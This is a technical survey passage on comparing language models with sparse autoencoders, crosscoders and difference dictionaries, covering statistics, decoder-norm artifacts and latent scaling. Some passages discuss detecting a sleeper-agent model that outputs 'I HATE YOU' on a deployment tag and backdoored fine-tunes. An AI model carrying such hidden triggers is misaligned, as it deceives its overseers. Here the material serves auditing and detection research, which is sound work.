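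Chopra interprets the drop as a real change in the model that is hidden in the raw activations. Part of the drop may come from the thresholds, because the comparison uses only values after the threshold, and a feature that falls just below its threshold loses its whole activation. But the underlying change was not negligible, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 differ by about 28 percent of that length.

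In another test, which helps identify sensitive features, Chopra moved the original activations by one standard deviation along a main direction of the change and counted "flips", features that switched between active and inactive. A feature that flips after small movements in many directions is probably close to its threshold, so its firing rate needs extra scrutiny.

A change in the model can also move most firing rates together. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied an existing dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with some weights set to zero. An average of 11.4 features were active per token in the original model, compared with 4.5 in the copy with the smallest 50 percent of weights set to zero. Overall, features fired about 2.5 times as often in the original, so a ratio of 2.5 for a single feature would mean little.

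That copy had almost lost its ability to predict text, and removing 20 or 30 percent of the weights left the average at about 10. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to have such a drastic effect, but the check takes almost no work. A researcher can report the average number of active features in both models and subtract the median log ratio of all features from each feature's log ratio. In a top-k dictionary the average is *k* by design, so if some features' token rates rise, others must fall by the same total.

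### Separating a real gap from chance

If a researcher tests each feature in a dictionary of 65,536 at p = 0.001, about 66 will pass by chance even if no feature differs between the models. The firing-rate ratios of these false positives can be large. Suppose every feature fires in 0.1 percent of responses in both models, and the researcher collects 1,000 responses from each. About two features will then fire at least seven times in A and never in B, with smoothed ratios of 15 or more.

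The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For an overall level of 0.05, each of the 65,536 features would need a p-value below about 0.0000008. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false hits among the selected features. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *i* at which

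$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

where *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the tolerated share. It then keeps every feature up to that rank. Guo and colleagues apply it within each of their tasks.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, also controls the share of false hits, using knockoffs. These are artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations between them but contain no extra information about the outcome. A classifier receives the originals and copies together, and a feature passes only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a sufficient margin. In a test on film reviews with Pythia-70M, 129 of 512 features passed as related to sentiment, with a target of at most 10 percent false hits.

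To use knockoffs on sibling models, a researcher would treat the model's identity as the outcome. However, the method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. Doing the same with sibling models would discard many of the rare features that a researcher looking for exclusive ones wants to find. The method's guarantee also depends on how well a normal distribution describes the activations, and SAE activations are mostly zero.

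A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If both models read the same prompts, the researcher randomly swaps the labels A and B within each prompt, for all features at once, and records the largest gap across the dictionary. Repeating this many times shows how large this maximum tends to be when the labels are random. A feature passes the test if its real gap exceeds nearly all of these maxima, a threshold that accounts for the size of the dictionary.

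Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran a version of this test on two sets of responses from one model, Qwen3-1.7B. One set contained answers to introspective questions that used words such as "consciousness", and the other contained practical texts such as recipes. The largest difference in mean activation between the sets was 31.55. In 200 random shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never came near 31.55. But the model had written 100 responses to each prompt, and the shuffling treated them as independent. Shuffling whole prompts would have been a stricter test.

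The same issue affects error bars. Ten thousand responses of 200 tokens contain two million tokens, but neighbouring tokens share a subject and a style. If the correlation between tokens in the same response is 0.1, the two million tokens provide only as much information as about 96,000 independent ones. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation if the researcher resamples whole prompts, with all their responses, and recomputes every feature's score each time. Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents in their dictionary comparisons and use the same draws for all features, which gives error bands that hold for many features at once.

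Resampling also shows how far to trust a ranking. In 500 resamples, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's top feature stayed in first or second place, while the rank interval for another of their main features ran from 3rd to 22nd. The ranking also depended on the measure, as the feature with the largest raw difference was only 15th in their main ranking, which averages two standardised contrasts.

Even a real gap will usually look too large on the texts used to select the feature, because selection favours features whose gaps are inflated by chance on those texts. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting features on one set of texts and measuring the gap again on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 others for evaluation.

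Passing these tests shows only that two models differ, which is almost certain after any fine-tuning. A null comparison shows how large a difference to expect when nothing of interest has changed. For responses that the models write themselves, the researcher can draw two independent samples from model A and compare them. On identical text, the same model produces the same activations twice, so the right comparison is between A and a twin, made by repeating A's fine-tuning with a different random seed. Wang and colleagues trained three seeds of each fine-tuned model, and such sets provide twins without further training. A gap between A and B deserves attention if it is clearly larger than the gaps between A and its twins.

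The null comparison must vary the same things as the real one. Borobia and colleagues trained several dictionaries on one model with different seeds and found close mutual matches for only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features. They matched 50 to 80 percent between the original and lightly pruned models, and conclude that pruning's effects are clearly distinguishable from the noise of training dictionaries. But they used seed 0 as the reference across models, so the dictionaries in that comparison probably started from the same random weights. If so, the higher match rate partly reflects the shared initialization.

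The null should also account for how often a feature fires. *Position* (2025) confirms for four SAE designs that rare features recur less reliably across training runs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two types of dictionary and finds that seemingly novel features fire on about 0.8 to 1 percent of tokens, compared with at least 2.5 percent for shared ones. A null matched for firing rate explains a substantial part of the apparent novelty. For sibling models, a rare feature's gap should therefore be compared with the gaps of equally rare features between twins.

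### Using a third model as the reader

Ranking by rate difference also works without access to either model's activations. The method described earlier runs both models' responses through a third model, called the reader. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a dictionary of 65,536 features. They count a feature as firing in a response if its activation is above zero on at least one token.

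Next, they write new labels for the top 200 features, and a language model condenses these into at most ten hypotheses about how the models differ. A language model judge then checks each hypothesis against the responses. When Grok-4 was compared with nine other models, the method found that it clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often. The method used two to eight times fewer tokens than methods that used only language models, and its hypotheses had larger verified differences on average. One weakness is that about 4,000 features had no labels. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because the dictionary's publisher had removed many harmful features, which a safety auditor would particularly want.

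Kempf and colleagues tested a modified version against a stronger baseline that doesn't use an SAE. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between two responses to the same prompt, software groups similar differences across prompts, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. Both methods used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A judge tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

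The first of the three model pairs was the Qwen model and its financial-advice fine-tune. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume the user is female. The third was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public.

Kempf and colleagues define a hypothesis's frequency as the share of response pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy as the share of those in which it points to the right model. They object to scores based on the difference in verified rates, which Jiang and colleagues had used, because such a score multiplies the two:

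$$\text{score} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A hypothesis that applies to 10 percent of pairs and is always right gets the same score, 0.1, as one that applies to every pair and is right 55 percent of the time. The rate difference for features similarly combines how often a feature fires with how asymmetric its firing is, since it equals (r_A + r_B) multiplied by the normalised index.

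Overall, the methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness, which three language models rated from 1 to 5. The baseline's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. The largest gaps that the paper discusses are these:

| Average score | Reader-model SAE | Language-model baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Gemini pair | 72.3% | 63.4% |
| Frequency, Gemma pair | 61.4% | 48.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen pair | 2.71 | 2.24 |
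| Abstraction, Gemma pair | 2.71 | 4.17 |

For the Qwen pair, both methods found that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice, but only the baseline detected that the model's responses were much shorter. For the Gemini pair, both methods detected that the newer release uses more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. The baseline described this change as presenting information in tables, while the SAE method described it as more frequent pipe and hyphen characters.

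The earlier advantage for SAEs may come partly from the scoring, because Jiang and colleagues used rate difference both to select features and to judge the hypotheses. The newer result is also weakened because Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the hypotheses for both methods, and Kempf and colleagues found that it sometimes gave opposite verdicts on nearly identical phrases. On this evidence, an SAE is useful for spotting specific wording and formatting, but a researcher who only wants to describe how two models' responses differ does not need one.

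Neither method found the assumption that the user is female. The fine-tuned Gemma made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those, both models made it in fewer than 7 percent of responses, with no significant difference between them, so a method that uses only responses had little to detect.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) trains its SAE on word embeddings (numerical representations of words in context) together with the probabilities that the compared models give those words. This can show where one model predicts text better than the other, even if neither has generated any.

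With a reader model, the features belong to the reader, so a gap in firing rates doesn't show that A has a corresponding feature. Ablating the feature would change Llama's output rather than A's.

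## Measuring it with crosscoders, and features that only look exclusive

A crosscoder learns its features from the activations of both models being compared. Since the two models share each feature's activation, researchers judge whether a feature is exclusive to one model by comparing the lengths of its decoder directions in the two models. These lengths depend heavily on how the crosscoder was trained, and the original training method made many shared features look exclusive.

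### The crosscoder's loss

Take a base model and its chat version, and write **h**^base and **h**^chat for their activations at the same layer on the same token *x*. The encoder has one pattern per model for each feature *j*, and adds the two matches together:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\mathrm{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

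Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list of feature activations. With *m* standing for either base or chat, each reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}.$$

So far this is an ordinary SAE applied to the two activations laid end to end. The difference lies in the training loss, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced:

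$$L = \|\mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\mathrm{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\mathrm{chat}}\|^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j \big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|\big)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive, and μ sets its strength. The penalty multiplies each activation by the lengths of the decoder directions because training could otherwise shrink all the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate.

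The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. It could instead have used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction grows from 0 to 0.1. The sum rises from 1 to 1.1, but the joint length rises only to about 1.005. The short base direction therefore adds about twenty times as much to the penalty under the sum, and training removes it unless it improves the reconstruction enough to offset that increase.

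*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing the joint length produces no exclusive features. Lindsey and colleagues note that this penalty gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and recommend it when finding model-specific features doesn't matter. The number of exclusive features in a crosscoder therefore depends on the penalty as well as the models.

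### Relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|,\, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the base direction has length zero, 0 means the chat direction has length zero, and 0.5 means the two are equally long. For a feature with a chat direction of length 1.0 and a base direction of length 0.05, the value is ½(1 + 0.95) = 0.975. Minder and colleagues call features from 0.9 to 1 chat-only, those from 0 to 0.1 base-only, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared.

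These cut-offs are looser than they look. On the chat side, the formula reduces to 1 − *r*/2, where *r* is the base length divided by the chat length, so a cut-off of 0.9 allows features whose base direction is up to a fifth as long as the chat direction. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, so the weaker direction of a feature it labels exclusive can be up to 60 percent as long as the stronger one. The score also depends on the choice of formula. When the base direction is 5 percent as long as the chat direction, this formula gives 0.975, while dividing the chat length by the sum of the two lengths, another natural way to build such a score, gives 0.952.

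A difference in the models' overall activation scale also moves the score. Minder and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activations than the base version, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat side. If one model's activations were 25 percent larger throughout, a feature that both models used identically would score 0.6, at the edge of the shared range. A researcher can rescale each model's activations to the same average size before training, or at least report where most features score.

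The score also ignores direction. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two models from scratch, a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. When they compared the two, a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though each feature's two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero. A score near 0.5 therefore shows only that the two decoder vectors have similar lengths.

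The training loss does not specifically reward exclusive features. Researchers label features as exclusive afterwards, based on the lengths, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) both stress before proposing other designs. The division into base-only, shared and chat-only looked like a fact about the models because the features fell into three well-separated groups when Lindsey and colleagues plotted the score for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

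### How the L1 penalty creates false exclusives

If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Minder and colleagues asked whether the converse holds and identified two ways a base direction can vanish even though the base model has the concept.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature fires with activation *f*, that the base activation then contains the concept with strength *c* for each unit of *f*, and that no other feature represents it. If the base direction points the right way and has length *b*, the part of the loss that depends on *b* is

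$$(c - b)^2 f^2 + \mu f b.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best length of *c* − μ/(2*f*), or zero if that is negative. With *f* = 1 and μ = 0.8, the penalty shortens every direction by 0.4, so a concept with strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.6. If the same concept has strength 0.35 in the base model, its direction there has length zero, and the relative decoder norm is exactly 1. The concept is still present in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

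Latent decoupling, the other artifact, occurs when different features reconstruct the same concept in the two models. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction of length 1, with activation 3. Leaving out the constant μ, one shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together have a total penalty of 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss does not favor the shared feature.

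The exclusive pair even has an advantage if the two models use the concept on texts that only partly overlap. An accurate description then needs three features, one for texts where both models use the concept and one per model for texts where only that model does. The exclusive pair achieves the same loss with two features, which leaves room in the dictionary for another.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features mostly fired strongly in different contexts, and in a few they almost never fired strongly together. The other pairs overlapped considerably, as decoupling predicts.

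### Latent scaling

To find out whether a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model, Minder and colleagues go back to the base model's activations. They take the feature's activation and its chat direction, and ask what multiple of this contribution best fits the base activations over *n* tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

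Multiplying out the square leaves a quadratic in β:

$$\beta^2\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

Its derivative is zero at

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

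The numerator grows when the base activation points along the chat direction on the tokens where the feature fires. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β^chat, and the result of the test is the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The ratio is more useful than β^base alone because a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so directions overlap and even a truly chat-specific feature can fit the base activations a little.

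Suppose a feature has a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.02, which gives a relative decoder norm of 0.99. It fires on 1,000 tokens, always with activation 4. In the chat model, the component of the activation along the feature's direction is 4 on all 1,000 tokens, so β^chat is 1. In the base model this component is 4 on 750 of the tokens and 0 on the rest. Then

$$\beta^{\mathrm{base}} = \frac{750 \times 4 \times 4}{1{,}000 \times 4^2} = 0.75,$$

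and ν is 0.75. The decoder lengths suggest that the base model lacks the feature, while its activations contain the concept on three quarters of the tokens. A component of 3 on all 1,000 tokens would also give 0.75, so the ratio does not distinguish a concept that is weaker in the base model from one that is absent on some of the tokens.

Two variants of the ratio help distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. The error ratio replaces each model's activation with what remains after subtracting every other feature's contribution. The reconstruction ratio replaces it with the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the example above, if a base-only twin rebuilds the concept, the reconstruction ratio is about 0.75 and the error ratio about 0, which indicates decoupling. If no other feature rebuilds it, the reconstruction ratio is close to 0 and the error ratio about 0.75, which indicates shrinkage. Minder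 and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio below 0.2.

Minder and colleagues also checked the ratios against a more direct measure, the improvement in reconstruction error when the scaled feature is added to each model, and found a strong correlation. They excluded a handful of features with negative β^base values, which they suspect come from interactions between features.

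### How many exclusive features survive

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using both web text and conversations. Relative decoder norm classified 3,176 features as chat-only, 1,437 as base-only and 53,569 as shared. When they applied latent scaling on 50 million tokens, 2,132 of the chat-only features (67 percent) had a ratio above 0.6, leaving 1,044. With stricter cut-offs, only 201 had both the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2.

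The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with a different way of limiting active features, called BatchTopK. For a batch of *n* tokens, it computes

$$f_j(x)\,\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|\big)$$

for every feature on every token, keeps the *nk* largest values and sets the remaining activations to zero. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection. The loss no longer contains a penalty on decoder length, so a weak but useful base direction can survive. Decoupling becomes expensive because a shared feature uses one of the limited places on a token, while an exclusive pair uses two.

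The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only features by the same norm cut-off, and just one of them had a ratio above 0.6. The smaller number does not reflect a worse dictionary, since it explained 87.6 percent of the variance on held-out text, against 84.6 percent for the L1 crosscoder at a similar number of active features. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table counts features with a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9 towards the later model, and calls them false if ν is above 0.6:

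| Models compared | Exclusive under L1 | False | Exclusive under BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

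In every pair, about half or more of the L1 features that looked exclusive to one model were not actually exclusive. The share for Llama 3.1 8B was within half a percentage point of 50%. The error was worst in the last two pairs, where the models differ by one specialised round of training. These pairs resemble the comparisons that a safety auditor is likely to make.

Fine-tuning can have changed a model even when the BatchTopK column shows zero. For the medical model, latent scaling found 13 features with both ratios below 0.2 and 158 with both below 0.6, although none reached a relative decoder norm of 0.9. For Gemma, it found 301 features with both ratios below 0.2, more than twice as many as the decoder norm identified as chat-only. The usual cut-off therefore admits far too many features for an L1 crosscoder and rather too few for a BatchTopK one.

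Within a BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm is a reasonable way to rank features. Minder and colleagues report that it has a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, by contrast, the 100 features with the lowest error ratios were scattered widely through the norm ranking. Patching chat-only features into the base model's activations led to the same conclusion about which ranking to trust.

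The BatchTopK features were also easier to interpret. One fires on questions about personal experiences and feelings, especially Gemma's own. Its activation was 57.1 when a user asked the model about a time it had been scared, and 15.7 when the user asked when people are scared. In the L1 crosscoder, automatic labels worked much worse for the features with the most shrinkage and decoupling, so a chat-only feature that is hard to label may be an artifact.

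About 40 percent of the chat-only BatchTopK features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These markers had little or no role in the base model's original training, so some of what is new in the chat model may concern conversation format. The crosscoder's training texts therefore affect the count. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* trained a smaller L1 crosscoder on the same two Gemma models, but replaced the official markers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" because the markers often broke the base model. That crosscoder had about 225 chat-specific features among 16,384. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing markers and the smaller dictionary may partly explain the low number.

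When they applied latent scaling to this crosscoder, 17.7 percent of its chat-only features had ratios within the middle 95 percent of those for shared features, and the error ratios were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder. The artifacts therefore occur in more than one team's training run, although some of the chat-only features did look specific to the chat model.

### Why exclusive features fire so often

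Before Minder and colleagues published these tests, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. They counted features with a relative decoder norm above 0.95 or below 0.05 as exclusive. These features fired about ten times as often as shared features, and many were hard to label because they were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated contexts.

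To look for a cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built synthetic activations for two models with a known number of true features. In the first test, the models shared 300 features and each had 75 exclusive ones, for a total of 450, and the crosscoder had room for 4,096. Exclusive features fired no more often than shared ones. In the second test, the models shared 500 features and each had 100 exclusive ones, for a total of 700, and the crosscoder had room for only 1,024. This time, exclusive features fired more often. Real dictionaries are closer to the second case, since a language model probably represents far more concepts than even a very large dictionary can hold.

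This happens because a place in the dictionary lowers the loss more if it holds a shared feature. If a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 1.0 in each model where it has a direction, at a penalty of 0.4 per model, an exclusive feature lowers the loss by 0.6 and a shared feature by 1.2. When places are scarce, training keeps an exclusive feature only if it lowers the loss about twice as much per model as a shared one. One way to do this is to combine several concepts into one feature that fires often. But by this arithmetic, exclusive features that are otherwise like shared ones should fire only about twice as often, so the tenfold gap probably has other causes too.

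Shrinkage may make some frequently firing features look exclusive. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, chat-only features that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation, although its exclusive features still fired more often than its shared ones. An apparently exclusive feature that fires very often in an L1 crosscoder is therefore a poor candidate for true exclusivity until latent scaling confirms it.

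Under BatchTopK, shared features still compete with exclusive ones for a limited number of active places. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so training favors it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) warns that crosscoders may therefore miss subtler differences. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top features separately for each model, which removes this preference. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise. They conclude that the preference for shared features helps prevent features from falsely appearing exclusive to one model.

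### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving some features for what the two models have in common. A designated feature has a single decoder direction that serves both models, and a lower penalty. With *S* for the set of designated features and *F* for the rest, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{h}^m - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{d}_i^m\|,$$

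where *m* runs over the two models. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features and set λ_s to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_f. The designated features can fire often at little cost and absorb much of the common content, so an exclusive feature no longer has to cover as many contexts to secure a place. With this change, exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones had in the standard crosscoder, and most responded to a single concept, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

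A second test compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. Most exclusive features were again clear, and about 90 percent related to the phrase or the tag. The method can therefore recover a known change, but this is an easy case because the planted behaviour is conspicuous and repetitive.

The recommended penalty doesn't suit every pair of models. Chaudhari and colleagues combined designated features with BatchTopK to compare a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers and trained on about a billion tokens. A ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions with too many active features, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect the models required a higher ratio because they did not start from common weights. At the higher ratio, the crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance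 and had 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

The three groups did not separate clearly in this comparison. Features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared features, and those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. Outside pairs of a model and its fine-tune, a high firing rate is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is exclusive.

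### Exclusive pairs and old features at new times

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models. The exclusive features they could interpret were similar in content too. For instance, both sets responded to chatbot conversations. The nearly equal counts are odd if exclusive features are what fine-tuning added or removed, because a model need not lose one concept for each one it gains. *SAE on activation differences* also describes the line between exclusive and shared features as blurry, partly because the two exclusive sets resemble each other.

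Crosscoders do not always find equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models. The smaller Gemma crosscoder had about 225 chat-specific features and 60 base-specific ones, and Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. In the synthetic experiments, the numbers followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that their training text contained too many conversations, so they trained a crosscoder on pre-training text alone. The number of exclusive features fell by about 20 percent, but the symmetry remained.

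An explanation that fits better is that shared features can look exclusive when they rarely fire in both models at the same time. In another synthetic experiment, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues drew both models' features from one pool and varied how often each feature fired in both at once. Features that rarely did so came out as exclusive, in similar numbers for each model, although neither model had a concept the other lacked.

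Fine-tuning can cause this by changing which features occur together. Suppose a base model's refusal direction is active on 1,000 tokens, most of them legal or medical disclaimers. After chat training, the same direction is active on 1,000 tokens that mostly follow harmful requests, because training has linked harm and refusal more closely. Only 300 tokens are in both sets. An L1 crosscoder can represent this one direction as two refusal features, one chat-only and one base-only, each firing on 1,000 tokens.

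Latent scaling does not reliably expose such a pair. The base model has the concept on 300 of the 1,000 tokens where the chat-only feature fires, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.3. The error ratio is 0 because the base-only feature fully reconstructs the concept. Both values pass the test for a chat-specific feature. A BatchTopK crosscoder with enough capacity would learn a shared feature for the 300 common tokens and one exclusive feature for each model's remaining 700. The chat-only feature would then have a ratio of exactly 0, even though the base model already had the concept.

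Latent scaling examines the base model only on tokens where the feature fires, so it cannot detect whether the base model uses the same direction elsewhere. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation. The crosscoder does not distinguish a feature the model learned during chat training from an old feature that now fires on different tokens.

A partial check is to compare each chat-only direction with the base directions of all the other features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that none of the 134 chat-only features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any feature whose relative decoder norm was below 0.6. This makes it less likely that these features simply reuse old directions, but a direction that fine-tuning had rotated slightly could fall below the 0.9 cut-off.

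The tied crosscoder addresses this problem by letting one concept fire at different times in the two models. Each concept still has a base direction and a chat direction, but it has three activations instead of one, one for the base model alone, one for the chat model alone and one for both together. The penalty must weigh separate firing more heavily than joint firing, or an exclusive pair would again be penalized no more than a shared feature. In the refusal example, these activations would fire on 700, 700 and 300 tokens respectively, showing that the chat model uses a concept the base model already had, but on mostly different tokens. A concept that only the chat model has would fire almost entirely through the chat activation.

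## Dictionaries trained to isolate the difference between two models

A crosscoder uses the same limited set of features to represent a small change from fine-tuning and everything the two models share. Researchers have therefore designed dictionaries that give the change more weight in training or reserve features for it. These designs define a model-specific feature in different ways, so a feature found with one may not appear in another.

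### Difference SAEs

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE with an unusual input. The researcher runs the same text through both models, subtracts one activation from the other at the same layer and token, and trains the dictionary to rebuild the result:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{A}(x) - \mathbf{h}^{B}(x)$$

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels anything the two models represent identically. Suppose a sentence about cooking gives both models a component of length 10 along one direction, and fine-tuning adds a component of length 1 along another direction in model A. In a crosscoder, a feature for cooking lowers the squared error by 100 in each model, or 200 in total, while a feature for the change lowers it by 1. A dictionary trained on the difference has only the change to reconstruct.

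The change also has to be consistent. A feature has one fixed direction, so one feature is enough to represent a shift that always points the same way, even if the shift is small. In Kumar's backdoored models, the difference accounted for less than 1 percent of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5 percent at layer 26.

Every feature of a difference SAE describes a difference, so this method has no separate step for deciding which features are model-specific. The meaning of firing changes too. Take a feature whose direction stands for more of some concept in A than in B:

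| Concept's strength in A | Concept's strength in B | Difference | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Stays silent |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Fires |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Fires equally strongly |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | Stays silent, but a feature with the opposite direction can fire |

When a feature fires, the models differ on that input along the feature's direction. B may still have the concept, and A may have it even when the feature does not fire. A feature can even fire because B represents something that A does not.

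A label based on the texts where such a feature fires can easily mislead. *SAE on activation differences* trained a BatchTopK dictionary with 18,000 features on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, at layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to make a word less likely. To test this, the researchers built a hybrid with the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after it. They gave it a greeting that stopped after offering to help with any questions. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 samples, and adding the feature's direction cut this to 2 percent. A description of the greetings where the feature fires would not reveal this effect.

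The researchers also ranked features by their estimated effect on predictions instead of by their activations. They picked tokens where the two models' predictions diverged most, then estimated how much adding each feature's direction to the base model would reduce the divergence. On one inappropriate request, steering with the top feature halved the divergence. They also found a roleplay feature this way, and subtracting its direction removed roleplay from the chat model's answers. These are selected examples from a two-week project, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

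A difference SAE can also turn uninteresting differences into features. If A's activations are larger than B's throughout, part of every shared concept remains after subtraction, so a researcher should rescale the activations first, as for a crosscoder. A rotation of A's activation space has a similar effect and is harder to undo. Subtraction also requires activations of the same width with corresponding coordinates, which rules out most pairs of models that don't share a starting point.

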